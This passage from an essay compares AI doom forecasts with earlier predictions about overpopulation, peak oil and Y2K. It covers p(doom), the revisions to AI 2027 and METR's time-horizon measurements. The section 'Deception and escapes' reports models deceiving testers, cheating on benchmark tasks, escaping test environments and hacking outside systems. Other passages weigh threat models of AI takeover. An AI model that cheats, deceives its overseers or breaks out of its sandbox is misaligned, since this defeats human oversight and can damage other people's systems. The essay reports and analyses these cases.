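Hubbert's American curve failed later and for a different reason. Dividing the equation by Q gives P/Q = k(1 − Q/U), so the ratio of yearly production to all past production should fall in a straight line as Q grows, until the oil is gone. Some peakists estimated U by extending that line. After 2008 the American ratio rose for years, which cannot happen on a single logistic curve. Production had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day by 2008, but shale oil raised it above 13 million by 2024. The United States has now produced well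 over 200 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's high estimate of what it would ever produce.

Some peakists reply that they meant conventional oil, which excludes shale, and output of conventional crude did flatten after about 2005. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère had written about conventional oil in the 1990s, so the distinction wasn't invented afterwards. But it doesn't support the forecast of catastrophe, since a tractor runs equally well on diesel from shale. The equation predicts only a peak in production, and peakists inferred the collapse of society separately. There was already evidence against that inference, because US production fell for most of the four decades after 1970 while the country imported oil and grew richer.

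### Y2K and the odds of recession

Y2K had a fixed date, so a single night would settle most of the argument, and forecasters could not claim afterward that the failures were still a decade away. But the doomsayers had assumed that repairs would not be finished in time. When the night passed quietly, their forecast was proved wrong, but this didn't show how dangerous the machines had been before they were repaired.

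Some of the forecasts were probabilities. By 1998, Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, was putting the chance of a worldwide recession from Y2K at 70 percent. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column in Communications of the ACM, calls him perhaps the most visible of the pundits who knew nothing about software. It also criticizes experts who did know the subject but "couched their positions in sophisticated statistics", for instance by saying that there was only a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Some people now hedge their forecasts about AI in the same way.

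A forecast stated as a probability can still score badly. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The world economy grew strongly in 2000, so Yardeni's 70 percent forecast scored 0.7² = 0.49. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and one of 10 percent would have scored 0.01.

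### What a p(doom) predicts

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Wright (2026) reports in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts his between 10 and 25 percent, while one of his researchers gave more than 10 percent within ten years. Amodei's range has no time limit, and "doom" can mean anything from extinction to a civilisation that has gone badly wrong, so two people who give the same number may be predicting very different things.

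No one obtained these numbers by counting past events. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that Hinton recently called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford, an economics columnist, compares p(doom) with the standard that the psychologist Philip Tetlock set for forecasters. Tetlock's standard is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, which is a poor way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

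Tetlock is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to get around this. AI forecasting systems estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, from a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths up to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will survive the smaller disasters and can check those forecasts, and a forecaster who gets them badly wrong deserves less trust on the larger ones. So far the systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. A good record on small disasters would be weaker evidence if, as Yudkowsky thinks, the worst outcome would happen without smaller disasters first.

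A forecast is also easier to score when it covers a broader event. In November 2026 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. This is one of the movement's most testable claims, because it has a deadline and most of the disasters it covers would leave survivors who could check it. Wennerberg (2026), however, quotes it in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* as a warning that Shlegeris had buried in qualifiers.

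### If anyone builds it

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of the outcome but give no date for it, and Yudkowsky objects to giving dates at all. Their claim therefore cannot fail by missing a deadline, as Ehrlich's did, and nothing that happens before somebody builds a superintelligence can refute it outright.

People can test parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim without risking the disaster it predicts, just as an engineer can test a bridge's steel without sending a train across. One part is that developers cannot read or set a model's aims. This part would be wrong if researchers learned to read those aims from a model's internal numbers and then correctly predicted how it would behave in situations new to it.

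The claim that good behaviour in today's models would not carry over to a superintelligence is harder to test. A dangerous machine might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so people who fear one tend to give good behaviour little weight. But if catching a model deceiving its testers raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, a model that passes the same test must lower it, at least slightly. Yudkowsky explained this rule of probability in a 2007 essay. The movement could address the problem by saying in advance which test results would lower its estimate, and by how much.

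### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Other forecasters try to predict when AI will be able to do particular things, such as replace human programmers. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research itself, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy" and included many details that readers could check later.

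The year in the title of AI 2027 was the group's mode, the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive. Many readers took the title as a prediction that it would arrive that year, but the group members' medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, ran from 2028 to 2032. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 percent to the years before 2027, 15 percent to 2027, 13 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and a smaller share to each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50 percent.

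The dates have moved several times since. The table shows when Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland expected an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a page by the group's own organisation, AI Futures Project.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
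|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | slightly sooner again | slightly sooner again |
| November 2026 | no single date: the authors' chances for "before 2028" ran from 35 to 65% | as for Kokotajlo |

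Kokotajlo's forecast date slipped by about two and a half years in the nine months to January, using the same statistic for both dates. That is a large change for nine months, but newspapers made it look larger, mostly by comparing the old mode with a new median.

In April the forecast dates moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they now thought the length of software task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs, was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed the dates only a little and stated explicitly that the forecasts assume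 development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The largest jump came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50 percent.

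A study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, did most to change the forecasters' minds. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed. If so, AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (80 percent of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7). The most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent.

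One study is weak evidence for such a jump. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR's public report omits the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause. Still, Kokotajlo's revisions differ from those of a prophet who always keeps the date the same distance ahead. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. It has since moved in both directions, each time with published reasons.

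Broader surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

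Because the 2050 date is for such AI "assuming that it happens", the experts' unconditional chance of it by 2050 is only about 40 percent (half of 80 percent), and their even-odds date is somewhere in the later 2050s. That is roughly thirty years after the date from Lifland and colleagues, although the panel set a lower bar for the AI's skill. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report on the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

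Forecasters who expected slower AI progress have also made mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

### "90 percent right"

Mueller objects that someone who says AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within ten years can later claim to have been "90 percent right". Morgenthau, who called nuclear war inevitable, at least risked his reputation. Mueller is correct about a single forecast of this kind. If nothing happens, a person who said 1 percent looks only slightly better than a person who said 10 percent, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, a ratio of 1.1.

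The factors from separate forecasts multiply. A person who gives 10 percent to each of 32 unrelated disasters, none of which happens, ends up about 20 times less credible than one who gave 1 percent to each. Short deadlines have the same effect. If Shlegeris repeated his 20 percent estimate every year for ten years and it was correct each time, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, and each further year without one would make the estimate harder to defend.

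Nor does a 10 percent forecaster gain by picking a vague number, provided that somebody keeps score. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, his expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of the average penalty is 2(p − q), where p is the stated probability and q is the believed one, so the penalty is lowest when the two are equal. Someone who believes 10 percent does worse on average by saying either 100 percent, as Morgenthau did, or zero. Mueller would prefer a bold claim because it is easy to refute, but an honest person who is unsure cannot make one. His complaint should be that most people with a p(doom) have published few other forecasts to judge them by. That complaint does not apply to Lifland, who leads the all-time table of a public forecasting competition.

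### Guesses inside the models

Landau-Taylor worries instead that forecasters feed wild assumptions into elaborate models and that readers mistake the resulting graph for evidence. Without the mathematics, he says, the forecasts are just well-read experts' feeling that advanced AI is coming soon. He cites a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra admits to assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" to advanced AI because it was simpler to analyse.

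A simple model from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows how far he is right. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is uplift today, v is the uplift at which AI can replace them, and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

D × log₂[(v − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, v = 20 and D = 5. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. He says he guessed the inputs. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4, but people are poor judges of their own speed, and a METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If u is 1.2, the automated coder arrives a year later. If u is 2 but the doubling time is ten months, it arrives in early 2030.

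Doubling the threshold v from 20 to 40 delays the coder's predicted arrival by only five months. Doubling the oil in Hubbert's calculation and assuming more chromium had equally little effect on those dates, because all three calculations use exponential growth. The date depends far more on whether growth continues at the same rate than on how large the limit is or how clever a machine must be. The price of oil made the assumption of steady growth wrong for the peak oil forecasts. A shortage of chips, data or money might do the same for AI, though so far in 2026 the surprises have mostly been towards faster growth.

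So intuition does enter these models, but Landau-Taylor overlooks that writing the guesses down let the forecasters discover they were wrong. In November 2026 a model failed because it had given less than a 4 percent probability to what METR measured, and its makers published a list of possible reasons. The same measurement would not have contradicted a vague feeling that AI is coming soon. Critics can also see which number to dispute. In July 2025 Lifland lengthened his median timeline by two years, partly because of corrections to an earlier model.

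Landau-Taylor also cites an argument by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock that pooled forecasts of events such as the arrival of superintelligence are uninformative. Two of the three still seem to think pooling such forecasts is worth trying, since Karger is the corresponding author of the expert panel's first report and Tetlock works on the project that Harford describes.

### Forecasts or business plans?

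*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) places Ehrlich, World3 and *AI 2027* in one tradition of computational doomsaying, which uses charts and simulations to lend authority to fear. Ben Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a course on forecasting, adds an objection that would not have applied to the earlier movements. He thinks scenarios like *AI 2027* summarise what engineers, executives and investors already say they intend to build. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts" and says no one should be impressed when companies with trillions of dollars make them come true.

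He is right about what such successes prove. In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted $100 million training runs, which a company can make happen by deciding to spend the money. A prediction deserves more credit when the companies don't control the result. For example, spending cannot guarantee that AI will speed up research, and no company wants its models to deceive it.

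The objection isn't very reassuring, though. A forecast can become more accurate when people work to make it come true. For decades chip makers treated Moore's law, the expectation that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, as a target, which helped make it accurate. By contrast, no oil company planned to run out of oil, and no bank planned to fail on 1 January 2000. If rich companies really are trying to build superintelligence, its arrival becomes more likely. Recht more or less accepts this, since he ends by saying that people should be scared of the technologists' desires.

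### Which AI claims can be scored

Several forecasts about AI will soon reach their target dates. For example, Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines what the company means by this term, which includes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

| Claim | When to score it | What would settle it |
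|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" by early 2027 | early 2027 | whether a model beats Nobel laureates in most fields |
| Shlegeris: maybe 20% that misaligned AI ends normal life within a year | November 2027 | plain observation, though one result says little about a 20% forecast |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | end of 2027 | whether a leading company would give up its human researchers before its AI |
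| Forecasting Research Institute: AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028 (superforecasters) or 2030 (experts) | 2028 and 2030 | METR's published measurements |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies | no date | only the building of one |

The forecast about eight-hour tasks is the easiest to check, because an organisation that did not make the forecast publishes the measurement. The forecast of a superhuman researcher is harder to check. No company is likely to dismiss all its scientists to test it, so somebody will have to judge what the AI would do in their place. This forecast also no longer applies if the laboratories slow down on purpose, and people may then disagree about whether they slowed down enough to count.

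Some of *AI 2027*'s predictions can already be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its quantitative predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the developments that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July and gave a range of 70 to 90 percent by August. They also admitted that the scenario was wrong to have the Chinese state merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and that it overestimated how prominent AI would become in a survey of public concerns.

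These are good scores for a detailed story about the future, but the forecasters graded themselves. In their first grading, they scored 58 to 66 percent averaging over categories and 75 or 84 percent averaging over individual predictions. In August they dropped some of the older predictions from the count. They disclosed all of this, but an outside grader with a fixed list of predictions would be more convincing.

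AI could reach every milestone on time and still turn out to be easy to control, so even perfect forecasts of its progress would leave the predicted loss of control untested. Hubbert correctly predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, and his success persuaded people that a collapse would follow, though his equation did not predict one. Harford describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never considered whether mainframes or laptops would supply it.

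Forecasters can get nearer to the last step by asking conditional questions. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) described hypothetical results to eight experts and ten superforecasters and asked how much faster AI would then progress and how it would affect society. Yudkowsky and his critics could do the same for catastrophe. Each could write down today how likely they would consider catastrophe if models were still hiding their aims from testers in 2028, and how likely if researchers could reliably read those aims by then. They could find out which had happened without waiting for a superintelligence.

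## What evidence could be seen before the predicted catastrophe?

People who heard the warnings about overpopulation in 1967, Y2K in 1999 or peak oil in 2007 could look for three kinds of evidence before the predicted catastrophe. Evidence of the driver shows that the trend behind the forecast is real. Evidence of small-scale harm shows that the trend has already hurt people somewhere, in roughly the way the forecast describes. Evidence for the last step shows that such harm would grow into a catastrophe. The first two kinds can exist without the third. Someone who fears that their house will slide down a hill can measure the rain and photograph the cracks in the walls, but this doesn't show that the house will slide, because most cracked houses don't.

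The overpopulation, Y2K and peak oil movements all had good evidence that the underlying problem existed and some evidence that it caused small-scale harm. They had little evidence that this harm would grow into a catastrophe, but many of their members argued as if the other evidence proved it would.

### Hunger in Bihar

Nobody disputed that the population was growing. Indian census takers counted 361 million people in 1951 and 439 million in 1961. Then the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. In Bihar, a poor northern state of about 50 million people, the grain harvest fell by roughly two fifths, and the state government declared a famine in 1967. The United States sent India about a fifth of its wheat crop. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, proposed using triage to decide which hungry countries should get food aid. They put India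 among those they thought aid could not save.

This was real harm of the kind Ehrlich predicted, and it was reasonable to worry more because of it. But officials counted the deaths from starvation in the low thousands, though they probably missed many because hungry people often die of disease. The Bengal famine of 1943 had killed about three million when India had fewer people. Anyone who compared the two could see that famine had become less deadly as the population rose. A pessimist could still answer that American grain had kept the death toll down and might not come next time.

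Ehrlich's most vivid evidence was weaker. *The Population Bomb* opens with a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum, which he says made him feel the problem of overpopulation. But Delhi then had about 2.8 million people, compared with about 8 million in Paris, according to Smithsonian's history of the book. He saw poverty and villagers arriving in a city with too few homes for them.

### Oil at $140 a barrel

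For decades before 2005, companies had found less oil each year than the world burned, and Hubbert had correctly predicted the peak in American production. Crude oil output then stayed almost flat for three years while the price more than doubled. Producers normally supply more of a commodity when its price is high, so this was better evidence of scarcity than any production curve.

The oil price rise of 2007–08 also did visible harm. Truck drivers blocked roads in Spain over fuel prices. Expensive fuel and fertiliser helped to raise food prices, which set off riots in several countries, and Haiti's prime minister lost his job as a result. The economist James Hamilton concluded in *Causes and Consequences of the Oil Shock of 2007–08* (2009) that without the price rise the American economy would probably not have been in recession before the autumn of 2008.

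Peakists even had something close to a test of the last step. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba and North Korea lost much of their cheap oil within a few years, a far steeper fall than most peakists expected for the world. In *Global energy crunch*, Jörg Friedrichs (2010) used both countries to study how societies might react to a peak. Both governments survived. Cubans lost weight, rode bicycles and planted vegetables on vacant city lots, but few starved. In North Korea, a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps many more.

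A sudden loss of oil can contribute to mass death, as it did in North Korea, and the severity depends heavily on the government's response. Peak oil advocates could fairly cite North Korea as a warning, but it was poor evidence that American supermarkets would empty. A rich country can outbid others for the remaining oil and cut a great deal of driving before it has to cut fuel for farming.

### The quiet year before Y2K

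The Y2K date faults were also real. In the mid-1990s, a Michigan grocer's tills crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Programmers who set test systems forward to 2000 found many more faults. But there was also an early check on the last step, and most people ignored that check.

Y2K predictions could be checked before 2000 because many computers already had to process dates in that year. Loans, insurance policies and budgets all involve future dates. New York State began its 2000 budget year on 1 April 1999, and most other American states began theirs on 1 July. Gartner, a consulting firm that advised companies on Y2K, estimated that 35 percent of all failures would happen during 1999. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005), who had publicly doubted the scare at the time, argues that this estimate implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999.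 Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even if nobody repaired anything more.

Zero is a little too neat, since a quiet year could also be luck. Suppose that N critical failures were on their way in total, that they were independent of one another, and that each had a 35 percent chance of striking in 1999. The chance of seeing none that year is

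0.65^N

Gartner estimated the share of Y2K failures that would occur before 2000. If that estimate was right and 20 critical failures were coming worldwide, the chance of seeing none before 2000 was less than one in a thousand. With seven failures, it was about 5 percent. After a quiet 1999, anyone who trusted Gartner's estimate could therefore be fairly confident that the new year would bring no more than about six critical failures. In a later blog post, *Y2K*, Quiggin remembers Gartner's share as about 30 percent, which would raise the six to eight.

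People who expected collapse had one good reply, which was that Gartner's 35 percent covered all failures, and most of those were in financial software that processes future dates. A controller in a power station needs only today's date, so a date fault would not appear until the year 2000 began. The figure might therefore have been right overall but wrong for the machines whose failure people feared most. Quiggin answers that such a device could hardly depend on the correct date, because a flat battery would then reset its clock and stop it from working. Engineers could also test a controller in advance by setting its clock forward, and many power companies did so.

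Another possible reason 1999 was quiet is that programmers had already repaired the systems that would have failed first. This matters a lot for judging whether the repairs were worth the money. A family deciding in November 1999 whether to move to a cabin had much less reason to care, because the quiet year was good news for them whatever its cause.

Minor faults before 2000 also gave reason to doubt the predicted catastrophe. According to the American government's final report, which Quiggin quotes, surveys taken before the new year found that over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. People kept fixing these faults before they could spread, which is evidence against the last step of the prediction, that one failure would bring down the next faster than anyone could repair them. Quiggin says none of this changed the prevailing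 view of how serious the problem was. The public may have taken more notice of the evidence than the experts did, since fewer Americans expected an economic breakdown at the end of 1999 than at its start.

### How long a task can AI do?

For AI, the driver is capability, and the best-known measure of it comes from METR. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and they record how long each task takes. They then give the same tasks to an AI model. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

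p(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t grows. METR calls h the 50 percent time horizon because the chance is one half when t = h. A model is reliable only on tasks much shorter than h. If β is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 40 hours has at least an 80 percent chance only on tasks of 10 hours or less.

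People often misread a 40-hour time horizon. It refers to tasks that would take a person 40 hours, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the model's odds vary from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

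METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon, the length of tasks AI models can complete, had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grown about 3.3 times a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the latest models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold growth a year.

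The speed of progress surprised even people who follow AI professionally. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one in five chance that it would pass about 40. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already looked much too low. The working-week horizon reported in November is close to her 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

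Scores on other tests rose as steeply. One is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the latest score on it in September 2026. Another is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People could solve all of these environments when the test launched.

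| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | none | 100% (November 2026) |

Test scores stop being informative near the maximum, but open problems have no such limit. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

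### How good are the measurements?

METR's exact figures are uncertain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the older set take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results determine a very capable model's score. METR added longer tasks in November, but it mostly estimated how long they would take a person. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

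METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any single estimate in it. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people who failed them. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that amounts to only about four months of progress at the present rate.

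In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the early part of the time-horizon curve less impressive than it looks, but it is no reason to discount the recent part.

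A more serious objection is that METR's original tasks have answers a computer can check, and most jobs don't. When METR added tasks that call for judgement, the models did worse. METR asked the models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

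In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do tasks given to them by the companies' own staff. He compared these with the time horizons that METR's trend would imply for the same models at 80 percent reliability. By his estimate, the implied horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, where the actual horizon was about nine minutes.

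A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or eighteen months at the current pace. If AI's office work improved as fast as its benchmark scores, Naam's finding would delay the forecasts by only those eighteen months. But he finds that office work improved much more slowly between June and October, so the gap grew. If that continues, the benchmark curve is a poor guide to what AI can do in an office. This is still the best evidence that the driver is weaker than it looks, though it covers only four months at one company, and Naam himself lists possible weaknesses, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.

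### Deception and escapes

AI has also misbehaved in ways that resemble, on a small scale, what the AI safety movement fears, sometimes in tests before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on its tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success.

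In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, meaning models that act on a computer with little supervision, had escaped their test environments and hacked systems outside them. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies. OpenAI also paused training its most capable models for eleven days in September after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

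In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a 2026 essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, computer scientist Timnit Gebru and linguist Emily Bender argue that poor security caused the hacking incidents. They think talk of a "runaway model" lets a company blame its product for its own carelessness.

Developers are responsible when poor security lets an agent leave its test environment, but that doesn't mean the agent is harmless. Poor security doesn't explain why the agent used the opening to do something its developers had not asked for. The most likely explanation is that training rewards results, so models learn shortcuts, including some that nobody intended. This requires no malice or wish for power, and it is what the argument about alignment predicts.

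The hacking by AI agents did far less damage than the food shortage in Bihar, so it is weaker evidence of small-scale harm. But it came from the mechanism that the forecast describes, since the agents themselves did it, whereas a drought caused the shortage in Bihar and population growth at most made it worse. Testers often design situations to elicit misbehavior from a model, so the rate of deception in a test is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

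### A driver that is also the danger

In the three earlier movements, the cause people measured could lead to catastrophe only if something else also failed. Population growth causes famine only if food supplies don't keep up. A fall in oil production becomes a disaster only if people cannot use less oil or switch to another fuel, and a wrong date matters only if a machine acts on it. Measurements of the cause did not show whether the other failure would happen.

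With AI, the driver of the predicted catastrophe is growing capability, which is also the power that people fear. A machine that took control from humans would need to carry out long, difficult technical projects without help and to break into computers. METR measures the first ability directly, and some of its tasks involve the second. Rising scores are therefore slight evidence for the catastrophe itself, as well as for its driver, whereas rising census counts were evidence only for the driver. The evidence is slight because a capable machine would also need aims that conflict with ours and an opportunity to act on them. It would probably need judgement too, since it could not look up whether a plan to deceive a government was working, and models have done worst at judgement.

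Much of the evidence about AI risk is public, and anyone can test a released model and publish the results. The evidence of population growth was also public. But Saudi Arabia kept the data on its oil fields secret, and in the 1990s only a company's own staff could search its code for Y2K bugs.

The forecast depends most on models that companies have not released, and outsiders know much less about those. METR examined Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. That reason may be sincere, but readers still have to trust the company about its own research, much as peak oil forecasters had to trust oil producers about their own reserves.

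### "AI is not going to kill all humans"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts much of the evidence of harm but rejects the step from there to human extinction. In September 2026 a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent, which he expects eventually, that they want to take over, which he does not expect soon, and that nobody can unplug them. Somebody would still have to show how this leads to the death of every human being, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone do so with "nuance and sophistication". He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about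 how wars work.

His argument amounts to breaking the last step into separate factors:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(it tries to take over) × P(nobody stops it) × P(everyone dies)

Each factor is the probability of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If the first three are, for illustration, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the chance of extinction is about 20 percent when the last is 0.9 and about 2 percent when it is 0.1. Two people can therefore agree on everything that METR measures and still differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the chance of extinction.

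Marcus has found a real gap, since people live on every continent and some live far from any computer. The usual reply compares humanity to a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster. This is a good reason not to demand a detailed scenario, but it is a weaker reply than it seems. Chess players start with equal forces, and we know from millions of games that skill decides who wins. Nobody has seen a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, so we don't know how far intelligence would make up for starting without an army or factories.

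A better answer is that the gap is only in the final factor. In the example, the chance that a machine takes control and nobody stops it is 22.5 percent, whatever happens to the population afterwards. Most people would call that a catastrophe even if everybody lived. Marcus's title rejects extinction by 2030, and he could be right about that even if the movement was right to be alarmed. A month later he warned that AI would cause deaths and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026: *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

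### AI as a normal technology

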